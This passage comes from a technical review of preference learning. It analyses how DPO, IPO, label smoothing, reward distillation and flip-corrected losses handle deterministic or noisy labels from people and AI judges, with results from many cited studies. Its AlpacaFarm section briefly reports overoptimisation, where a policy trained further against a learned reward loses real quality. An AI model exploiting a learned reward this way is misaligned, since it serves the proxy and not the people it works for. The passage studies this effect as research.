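To see how training changes the probabilities, they study a very simple language model that picks each word independently. Suppose the chosen answer is "the cat sat" and the rejected one is "the dog sat". The training signal comes only from the words that differ, so "cat" becomes more likely and "dog" less. As "cat" takes more of the total probability, "the" and "sat" become less likely. Eventually the probability of "the cat sat" falls, while that of "cat cat cat" rises. The effect is worse when the two answers are very similar. Real language models choose each word in context, which makes such an extreme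 result less likely, but other researchers have observed chosen answers losing probability in real DPO training.

### Tasks with right and wrong answers

Labels in mathematics and programming really are deterministic, because a correct solution always beats an incorrect one. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (Oh, Choi and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes DPO poorly suited to such data. Its main experiments used 12,000 maths problems with eight sampled solutions each, and a program checked the final answers. The paper compares DPO with seven other methods, including its own, Future Policy Approximation (FPA). The table shows average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks.

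| Model | Before training | DPO | FPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 38.8% | 47.9% | 51.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43.6% | 45.6% | 49.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 29.6% | 29.7% | 30.9% |

DPO did not ruin any of these models. It ranked second of the eight methods on the first model and last on the second. The gap would become infinite only if training never stopped, and ordinary training runs stop well before that.

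However, long solutions make large gaps easy to reach. Oh and colleagues ran DPO at τ = 0.1, where an implied gap of 5 means the odds of the correct solution over the incorrect one have grown by a factor of e^50. For a solution of 500 tokens (words or parts of words), this requires an average change of only about 10% per token.

Experiments by Oh and colleagues also suggest that the sigmoid is not the only cause of the problem. FPA builds on a simpler method that raises the probability of correct solutions and lowers that of incorrect ones, without a reward gap or logistic loss. Correct solutions still lost probability under this method, and in a long run accuracy fell sharply after about 14,000 steps. Oh and colleagues attribute this to the text that correct and incorrect solutions share. A wrong solution may contain many correct steps, and lowering its probability makes those steps less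 likely in correct solutions too. They found that correct and incorrect answers pulled the model in more strongly opposed directions on maths problems than on film reviews or chat.

FPA forecasts how probable each solution will be later in training and uses that forecast to weight the current updates. If it forecasts that an incorrect solution will become very unlikely, it stops pushing that solution's probability down before that happens. In a test on Qwen3-4B-Base, the simpler method reached an average accuracy of 46.3%. Using the forecasts only for incorrect solutions raised this to 47.9%, and using them for both correct and incorrect solutions raised it to 51.8%. Using them only for correct solutions made the model collapse to 18.6% accuracy.

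Protecting the correct solutions directly was less reliable. One variant of DPO adds a penalty whenever a correct solution becomes less likely than it was at the start. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this variant reached 47.2% accuracy, compared with 45.6% for DPO, but it reduced the Llama model's accuracy from 29.6% to 25.0%.

### What sets the gap in each remedy

When the labels on a pair never vary, they don't provide information about the size of the gap, so several methods use something else to keep it finite.

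| Method | What sets the gap | Gap for a pair whose labels all agree |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic loss alone | nothing | infinite |
| Early stopping | number and size of training steps | grows like the logarithm of the steps |
| IPO | a fixed target | 0.5 |
| Label smoothing at 10% | an assumed error rate | 2.2 |
| Soft labels | share of labellers who chose each answer | infinite |
| Reward distillation | a separate reward model | whatever that model predicts |

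For the methods that train a policy directly, the gap here is the implied one, τh.

**IPO.** Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the problem in DPO to the log-odds. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO in effect maximise an answer's average log-odds of beating its rivals, which have no upper limit. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) maximises the average probability of winning instead, and this can never exceed 1. For a dataset of labels, it becomes a squared loss:

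loss = Σ (h − 1/(2τ))².

The target comes from counting each label twice, once in each order. The target for h is 1/τ when the label is read as "chosen over rejected" and 0 when it is reversed. The best compromise is halfway, at h = 1/(2τ), so the implied gap τh is 0.5.

When two answers start out equally likely, a policy trained with IPO therefore gives the chosen one 99.3% of the time at τ = 0.1, 62% at τ = 1 and 51% at τ = 10. These figures are correct for A against B only because the true gap happens to be 0.5. IPO would give B the same lead over C, where the true gap is 1.5. In the experiment with three answers, the policy stayed close to its starting point when τ was large, as intended.

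When labels conflict, IPO uses their proportions. If the better answer in a separate pair wins a share p of the comparisons, the implied gap is p − 0.5. Win rates of 62.2% and 81.8% thus give gaps of 0.12 and 0.32, a ratio of 2.6 instead of 3, because IPO in effect uses the straight-line link described earlier.

Using a fixed target for every pair can also produce odd results when pairs share answers. If the labels rank A above B and B above C, IPO fits a gap of 0.5 to each pair, so A leads C by 1. A third label ranking A above C is consistent with the first two, but its target is also 0.5, so adding it reduces A's lead over C to 0.67 in the best fit. Fisch and colleagues prove that this happens for chains of any length above two.

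A finite ratio between two answers' probabilities also doesn't keep the whole policy near its starting point. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO limits how far the ratio moves but not how far each probability moves, so both answers could still lose probability to a third.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that the fixed target may also be too small to correct a starting policy that prefers the rejected answer. For example, if the policy starts out favouring the rejected answer by 20 to 1, a perfect IPO fit at τ = 1 still leaves that answer favoured by about 12 to 1, because the fit multiplies the odds of the chosen answer by only e^0.5.

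DPO can have the same problem if training stops early. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) treats DPO as a smoothed ranking loss whose target depends on the starting policy. In the same example, raising the odds of the chosen answer tenfold lowers the DPO loss from 0.69 to 0.10, but the policy still prefers the rejected answer by 2 to 1. The paper proposes a version of DPO whose target margin is never negative, so a low loss requires the policy to prefer the chosen answer.

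**Label smoothing.** This method treats each label as if it had only a 90% chance of being right. The loss for a pair becomes

−0.9 log σ(g) − 0.1 log σ(−g),

which is lowest when σ(g) = 0.9, or g = ln 9 ≈ 2.2. The gap is the same whether the chosen answer is slightly better or far better. Smoothing at 1% would raise it to 4.6. If the pairs share answers, the gaps again have to compromise. For one label on each pair of A, B and C, 10% smoothing gives 1.6 between A and B and 1.6 between B and C. This is a reasonable way to allow for label flips, which are equally likely on every pair, but it adds no information about the size of any gap.

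The pessimistic version of DPO from Fisch and colleagues has much the same effect. It adds a penalty, weighted by τ/α, for giving low probability to answers the starting policy would produce. In their simplified analysis, the best implied gap is ln(α − 1) for every pair, which is again 2.2 at α = 10.

**Soft labels** use the share of labellers who chose each answer as the training target. With enough labels from a labeller who follows the sigmoid, the logistic loss recovers the true gaps, as described earlier. This is the only method in the table that gets the sizes of the gaps directly from the labellers. It needs repeated labels, and it doesn't help if the labeller is deterministic, because one answer then always gets 100% of the choices.

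Developers with one label per pair can use a model's own predictions as soft labels. Fisch and colleagues mention one such method, iterative data smoothing, in which a trained model softens the labels during RLHF. The softened labels then reflect the model's confidence, which depends partly on how long it has trained.

**Reward distillation.** The main proposal from Fisch and colleagues is to train a reward model r̂ first and then fit the policy's implied gaps to it, by minimising

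(r̂(A) − r̂(B) − τh)².

A network's outputs are always finite, so the policy's gaps are too. If the data cover all pairs of answers, the result is the same policy that RLHF would produce with that reward model. The target can differ from pair to pair, unlike in IPO. But if the labels were deterministic, the reward model's gaps depend on its training time and regularisation, and so do the policy's.

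Fisch and colleagues tested distillation on summaries of Reddit posts. They used one reward model as the true reward, relabelled the data with it, and built training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary was preferred in between 20% and 80% of pairs. When the longer summary was preferred in half the pairs or fewer, every version that used distillation achieved significantly more true reward than DPO and IPO. Pessimistic DPO, which also has finite gaps, had no advantage over distillation. This suggests that the benefit comes from using a reward model to set the gaps, not just from keeping them finite. However, they designed the experiment to test biased data, so it does not isolate the effect of deterministic labels.

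The gain on ordinary data was small. In a helpfulness test, a version with several reward models beat the starting policy 65.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for DPO.

Distillation can also help with close pairs. Nath, Jung and colleagues (2024) found in *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* that the two answers had equal scores in about 17% of the pairs in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset. If such a pair has a single label, the logistic loss widens its gap without limit, as it would for a good answer against a terrible one. Their method trains the policy to match a reward model's gaps while also learning from the labels, and the resulting policies earned higher rewards than those trained with DPO.

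*Margin Adaptive DPO* (Rho, 2025) enlarges the small gaps between a reward model's scores and shrinks the large ones before training the policy. For instance, it might double a gap of 0.5 to 1 and halve a gap of 5 to 2.5. On Reddit summaries, this beat the strongest rival by about 5% at standard settings. Most of the gain came from enlarging the small gaps, so the method helped more by learning more from close pairs than by restraining overconfidence.

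Early stopping requires no change to the loss, and it is probably what keeps most DPO runs from collapsing. Nath and colleagues call it ad hoc. Fisch and colleagues point out that pairs of similar answers deteriorate sooner than dissimilar pairs, so stopping early enough to protect the similar pairs leaves the policy undertrained on the dissimilar ones.

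## Errors in human labels and in simulated labellers

The right remedy for a dataset depends on the mistakes its labellers make. Repeated labels give the most direct evidence of those mistakes. When shown the same pair again, a deterministic labeller always gives the same answer, while a labeller who follows the sigmoid changes answers more often if the two options have similar rewards.

If a labeller picks the better option with probability p, independently each time, two labels on the same pair agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², since both must be right or both wrong. The formula also applies to two people with the same reward function and the same reliability. Label flips, by contrast, reverse a label with a fixed probability regardless of the reward gap, so they lower agreement equally on every pair. The table compares a labeller with β = 1 with a deterministic labeller whose labels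 are flipped 10% of the time.

| Comparison | Better answer wins, β = 1 | Two labels agree, β = 1 | Better answer wins, 10% flips | Two labels agree, 10% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 62% | 53% | 90% | 82% |
| B over C | 82% | 70% | 90% | 82% |
| A over C | 88% | 79% | 90% | 82% |

Agreement is lower than accuracy in every row. If every pair were equally hard, an agreement rate of 68% would mean that labellers are right 80% of the time.

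### How often people agree

The 68% figure comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), in which people compared two chatbot answers to their own past questions, one of which drew on stored memories about them. Ten participants returned three days later and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". The sigmoid predicts a difference in this direction, but it could be chance, since the groups had only 46 and 29 comparisons. If the two rates are accurate, they imply log-odds of about 1.7 and 0.9, so a "much better" gap would be roughly twice a "slightly better" one.

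How often people agree depends heavily on the task. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed on only 56.0% of pairs, when guessing would give about 50%. In *ReFigBench* (2026), which tests how well AI systems rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, annotators agreed on 59.1% of 154 pairs. The human annotators for *TaP* agreed on nearly 80% of 300 samples. Some of the variation between studies comes from how they treat ties. *MindTailor* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which people agreed about 63% of the time when a tie counted as an answer, and 81% of the time when it didn't. People can also disagree because their values differ, so inconsistency in one person's repeated answers is better evidence of noise.

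Several studies suggest that annotators agree more when the gap in quality between two answers is larger. People in *STATe-of-Thoughts* were more consistent on pairs that an AI judge had scored far apart. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, examined HelpSteer3, a dataset whose annotators also rate the strength of each preference from 1 to 3. They hid one annotator's judgement at a time and kept the case only if the remaining annotators all favoured the same answer. The hidden annotator agreed with the others 96.35% of the time when the others' average strength rating was 1.5 or less, and 100% when it was higher.

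Those rates exclude any case where the remaining annotators disagreed, so they don't measure the dataset's overall agreement. About 96% of the pairs still provided at least one usable case, which is surprising given how often people disagree elsewhere. The released data may already exclude contested judgements.

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) links disagreement to indecision more directly, by recording how annotators read. Annotators who went back and forth between the two answers at least twice disagreed with each other more often. This fits the idea behind the sigmoid that close comparisons are hard to settle. But none of these studies can establish the shape of the curve, because strength ratings and AI scores are only proxies for the true reward gap.

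People's errors also don't always cancel out. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues studied ratings instead of comparisons in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026). One person rated the same chatbot reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated the harm of two differently worded versions of the same request, for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, at 100 and 0. Annotators with above-median inconsistency rated requests an average of 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistent annotators may have thought the requests less harmful, so this doesn't prove that inconsistency lowered their ratings, but it does show that averaging everyone's answers is not a neutral way to remove noise.

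Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A 75% of the time may have a real but weak preference, as a random utility model assumes. They object that the model also attributes such a preference to someone who has no opinion or is reacting to the wording.

### AI judges as labellers

AI judges tend to repeat their answers more consistently than people do, but those answers can still be wrong. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including models released in early 2026, in about 541,000 judgements. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers compared by human experts, the judges matched the human choice 79–85% of the time, excluding cases the human called a tie. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, their scores ranged more widely, from 65% for Qwen 3 8B to 96% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

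They also showed each pair in both orders. A judge without position bias would pick the first answer half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of this, Gemini 2.5 Flash was off by 12.5 points and Qwen 3 8B by 19.2. Yet Flash and Qwen both had a test-retest reliability above 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Labels from such a judge are nearly deterministic, but they follow a reward function that includes a bonus for position. Averaging over both orders would largely remove this bonus, whereas a majority vote over repeated queries in the same order would leave it in place.

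*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) studied random variation by asking two older OpenAI models to judge each of 29 pairs of answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts on a pair differed from its most common verdict on that pair. If this rate had applied to every pair, only about one pair in 1,500 would have received the same verdict in all 50 trials. But one model never changed its verdict on 8 of the 29 pairs, and the other never did on 10, which is strong evidence against labels flipping at a uniform rate. Many of the unstable pairs had nearly equal average scores, as the sigmoid would predict. However, the study is small, and it shuffled the order of the answers, so position bias probably caused some of the reversals.

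Agreement between different judges shows a similar pattern. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) reports average agreement of 78%, with the lowest agreement on answers from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-14B, two sizes of the same model. The judge in *ReFigBench* matched people's clear preferences 72.4% of the time, and more often when its two scores were further apart. For *MindTailor*, any two of the three judges agreed on 82–91% of the comparisons that neither called a tie, and the AI annotators for *TaP* agreed more than 90% of the time. High agreement is evidence that the labels are accurate only if the judges don't share biases.

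### What label flips do to the fitted rewards

People and AI judges probably make two kinds of error. They sometimes mislabel close pairs, and they occasionally flip the label on an easy pair by misreading it or pressing the wrong button. Even at a modest rate, these flips affect the fitted rewards very differently from errors on close pairs.

If deterministic labels rank A above B above C, flipping 10% of the labels for each pair gives the higher-ranked item a win rate of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, odds of 9 to 1 for A over B and for B over C imply odds of 81 to 1 for A over C, a win rate of 98.8%, so no set of rewards can produce 90% on all three pairs. The same problem arises with any strictly increasing link function, because the reward gap between A and C must be larger than the gap between A and B or between B and C.

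The logistic loss therefore has to compromise. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best fit has equal gaps g between neighbouring answers, where

σ(g) + σ(2g) = 0.9 + 0.9.

The left side is the model's expected number of wins for A in one comparison with each rival, and the right side is the average number in the data. The solution is g ≈ 1.6. The fitted model predicts that A beats B 84% of the time and C 96% of the time, so its predictions are too low for the close pairs and too high for the distant one. The fit recovers the order of the answers but not their true gaps of 0.5 and 1.5. Applying 10% label smoothing to unflipped labels gives the same fit.

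Even the order of the answers can be wrong if some pairs are compared much more often than others. Suppose four answers rank A, B, C, D from best to worst, and almost all the comparisons are of A with D, B with C, and C with D. If 10% of the labels are flipped, each of these pairs on its own implies a reward gap of 2.2. A then ends up 2.2 above D, but B ends up 4.4 above D because it is 2.2 above C, which is 2.2 above D, so B wrongly ranks above A. A few direct comparisons that favour A over B are not enough to reverse this, and collecting more labels in the same proportions doesn't help.

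Flips also affect labels that were already noisy. Flipping 10% of the labels from a labeller with β = 1 lowers the win rates from 62%, 82% and 88% to 60%, 75% and 80%. The fitted gaps shrink from 0.5 and 1.5 to about 0.37 and 1.09, so their ratio hardly changes. Large gaps shrink proportionally more because no win rate can exceed 90%. For example, a true gap of 6 on a separate pair would be fitted as about 2.2.

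### Simulated teachers in robotics

Researchers can study these effects under controlled conditions by writing the labeller themselves. Early experiments in robotics mostly used a deterministic one. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, argued that this was unrealistic and built a benchmark around several simulated teachers:

- The oracle always prefers the segment with the higher total reward.
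- The stochastic teacher follows the sigmoid with β = 1.
- The mistaken teacher is an oracle whose labels are flipped 10% of the time.
- The equal teacher calls a tie when the two totals are close.
- The skipping teacher declines to answer when neither segment earns much reward.
- The short-sighted teacher gives more weight to the end of each segment.

They tested two learning methods on two simulated walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. One was PEBBLE, which explores a range of behaviour before asking for labels, and the other was an updated version of the method from Christiano and colleagues. Each agent's score was its true return divided by that of an agent trained on the true reward. Both methods learned fairly well from the oracle, equal and skipping teachers, but they often did poorly with the stochastic and mistaken ones, and label smoothing didn't help.

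On harder tasks such as walking on four legs, the equal and skipping teachers were more useful than the oracle. This makes sense for the equal teacher, because a tie shows that the two rewards are close, while the oracle's label on the same pair would push the fitted rewards apart.

The stochastic and mistaken teachers are hard to compare because the effect of β = 1 depends on the scale of each task's rewards. A teacher with β = 1 mislabels 27% of pairs whose rewards differ by 1, but only about one in 22,000 pairs whose rewards differ by 10. The mistaken teacher mislabels 10% of both. A drop in performance could therefore reflect either the number of errors or which pairs are mislabelled.

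The oracle remains common. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, used it for their main comparison of robot-learning methods on eight tasks. Other recent work uses more realistic noise. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, add random error to the rewards before comparing them, so most mistakes fall on segments with similar rewards. This is close to Thurstone's model. But they leave out pairs whose rewards differ by less than a tenth of the standard deviation, the pairs where that noise would matter most.

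### Why AlpacaFarm added noise

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *AlpacaFarm* that simulated labels for language models could be too consistent. They wanted a cheap substitute for crowdworkers that would lead researchers to the same conclusions. GPT-4 with a single prompt agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, almost as often as another person did (66%). But a single GPT-4 label differed from the majority of three others only about 10% of the time, compared with 35% for human labels.

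Dubois and colleagues therefore created 13 simulated annotators by varying the model and the prompt, which raised the figure to 26%. Flipping 25% of the labels raised it to 43%, somewhat above the human level.

The extra noise changed the results of policy training. With human labels, the policy's win rate first rose and then fell as optimisation went on, a pattern called overoptimisation. The noisy simulated labels reproduced this pattern. With plain GPT-4 labels, the win rate did not fall, so a researcher would have concluded that it was safe to optimise for much longer. The plain labels also made picking the best of 1,024 answers look much better than proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, whereas PPO did better with human labels.

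In a further test, overoptimisation was strongest with both the 13 annotators and the flips, but it also seemed to occur with flips alone. Dubois and colleagues suggest that variable labels make the reward model less accurate, and a rough calculation supports this. Flipping a quarter of the labels moves every win rate halfway to 50%, and detecting a difference half as large takes at least four times as many labels. The 10,000 labels with flips therefore carried at most as much information as about 2,500 without them, so the policy could much sooner exhaust what the reward model had learned.

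Realistic noise was useful for testing methods but not for training a model to deploy. When people compared outputs with those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model, the policy trained with PPO on noisy simulated labels won 43% of the time, about the same as the starting model (44%). Training on plain GPT-4 labels raised the win rate to 50%, and training on human labels raised it to 55%. The difference between the two kinds of simulated label can't be attributed to the flips alone, because the mix of annotators also changed. The scaling experiment by Aouad and colleagues, described earlier, isolates noise better, but its errors followed the sigmoid.

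### Errors that depend on what the labeller sees

People are more likely to make mistakes when two behaviours look alike or when an important detail is hard to see. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested errors of this kind. They started with deterministic labels on simulated movement tasks and reversed 10–40% of them in different ways:

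- Uniform noise flips labels at random.
- Similarity noise makes a flip more likely when the two movements are alike.
- Margin noise flips the pairs whose rewards the learner currently predicts to be closest.
- Hybrid noise targets pairs that are both alike and close in predicted reward.

The learner used *RIME* (2024), a method designed to resist wrong labels. It may discard or reverse a label that strongly contradicts the reward model's prediction. The table shows the average true return over five runs on two of the tasks.

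| Type of noise | Walker, 10% wrong | Walker, 40% wrong | HalfCheetah, 10% wrong | HalfCheetah, 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 848 | 120 | 652 | 309 |
| Similarity | 777 | 360 | 585 | 270 |
| Margin | 918 | 113 | 550 | 2 |
| Hybrid | 762 | 170 | 562 | 0 |

The results vary widely between runs, with standard deviations often above 100, so many of the smaller differences could be chance. On HalfCheetah, margin and hybrid noise at 40% prevented almost all learning, while uniform noise at the same rate did not, and this collapse is too large to attribute to chance. *RIME* has trouble with margin noise because when the model scores a pair as close, a wrong label differs only slightly from its prediction.

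Filtering often did not help. Li and colleagues compared *RIME* with three methods that have no filter. *RIME* did not come first in 94% of the settings on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on a four-legged robot.

Margin noise and the sigmoid both concentrate errors on close pairs, but margin noise is much harsher. Under the sigmoid, a labeller gets a close pair wrong at most half the time, so enough labels will reveal the better option, whereas margin noise gets every pair below its threshold wrong. Its errors also depend on the learner's current predictions, which may have little to do with the true gaps.

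Li and colleagues also had AI models that can interpret images act as teachers. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the smallest model mislabelled 45.8% of pairs. The agent still reached a return of −201 (closer to zero is better), compared with −2,237 when the same share of labels was flipped uniformly. Most of the model's mistakes involved nearly identical images, where a wrong label does little harm. The error rate alone therefore doesn't show how useful the labels are for learning.

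But this advantage did not hold for the larger models. Labels from one with a 7.0% error rate led to a return of −158, compared with −22 for uniform flips, and labels from one with a 0.8% error rate led to −46, compared with −23. The larger models had only one run each, so these comparisons are weak. In a harder task, pushing a football into a goal with a robot arm, no model's labels were good enough to teach the agent.

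### A loss that corrects for flips

If the flip rate is known, a learner can include it in the model instead of trying to identify individual wrong labels. Let f be the flip rate and g the fitted reward gap in favour of A. A label favours A either because the labeller preferred A and the label was recorded correctly, or because the labeller preferred B and the label was flipped:

P(label favours A) = (1 − f)σ(g) + f(1 − σ(g)) = f + (1 − 2f)σ(g).

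Li and colleagues use the same mixture to define a mistaken teacher. Putting it into the maximum-likelihood loss gives

loss = −Σ log[f + (1 − 2f)σ(r̂(chosen) − r̂(rejected))].

For the labeller with β = 1 whose labels are flipped 10% of the time, the win rate of A over B is 59.8%. The corrected loss is lowest when 0.1 + 0.8σ(g) = 0.598, which gives σ(g) = 0.622 and recovers the true gap of 0.5. The gap between B and C also returns to its true value, 1.5. If the labels were deterministic before the flips, the corrected gaps grow without limit. This is correct because the finite gaps of 1.6 came from the flips and contained no information about the size of the true gaps.

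The correction also limits the influence of a label that contradicts a confident prediction. If the model has a gap of 5 in A's favour and a label favours B, the ordinary logistic loss reduces the gap with a gradient of magnitude 0.99. With f = 0.1, the magnitude is only 0.05, because the corrected loss treats the label as probably flipped. This helps if the model is right, but if the model is confidently wrong early in training, the correct labels that could fix the error will also have little effect.

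The learner has to know the flip rate f, and a wrong value distorts the reward gaps it infers. If none of the labels are flipped but the learner assumes that 10% are, it infers gaps of 0.63 and 2.16 from win rates of 62.2% and 81.8%, instead of the correct 0.5 and 1.5. Christiano and colleagues set f in advance by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which amounts to a flip rate of 5%.

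A developer could instead estimate f by including pairs with an obvious answer, such as a good response against gibberish. A labeller who follows the sigmoid makes almost no mistakes on these, so the remaining errors are mostly flips. Repeated labels on ordinary pairs can also help, but they need to cover more than one pair, because a win rate of 90% could come from a deterministic labeller with 10% flips or from a labeller with β = 1 and a gap of 2.2. Comparing three answers distinguishes the two, because the best answer beats the worst 90% of the time with the deterministic labeller and more often with the other.

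The correction also assumes that the flip rate f is the same for every pair. If labellers usually choose the worse of two answers because it looks more polished, correcting for a 10% flip rate makes the learner more confident that the worse answer is better.
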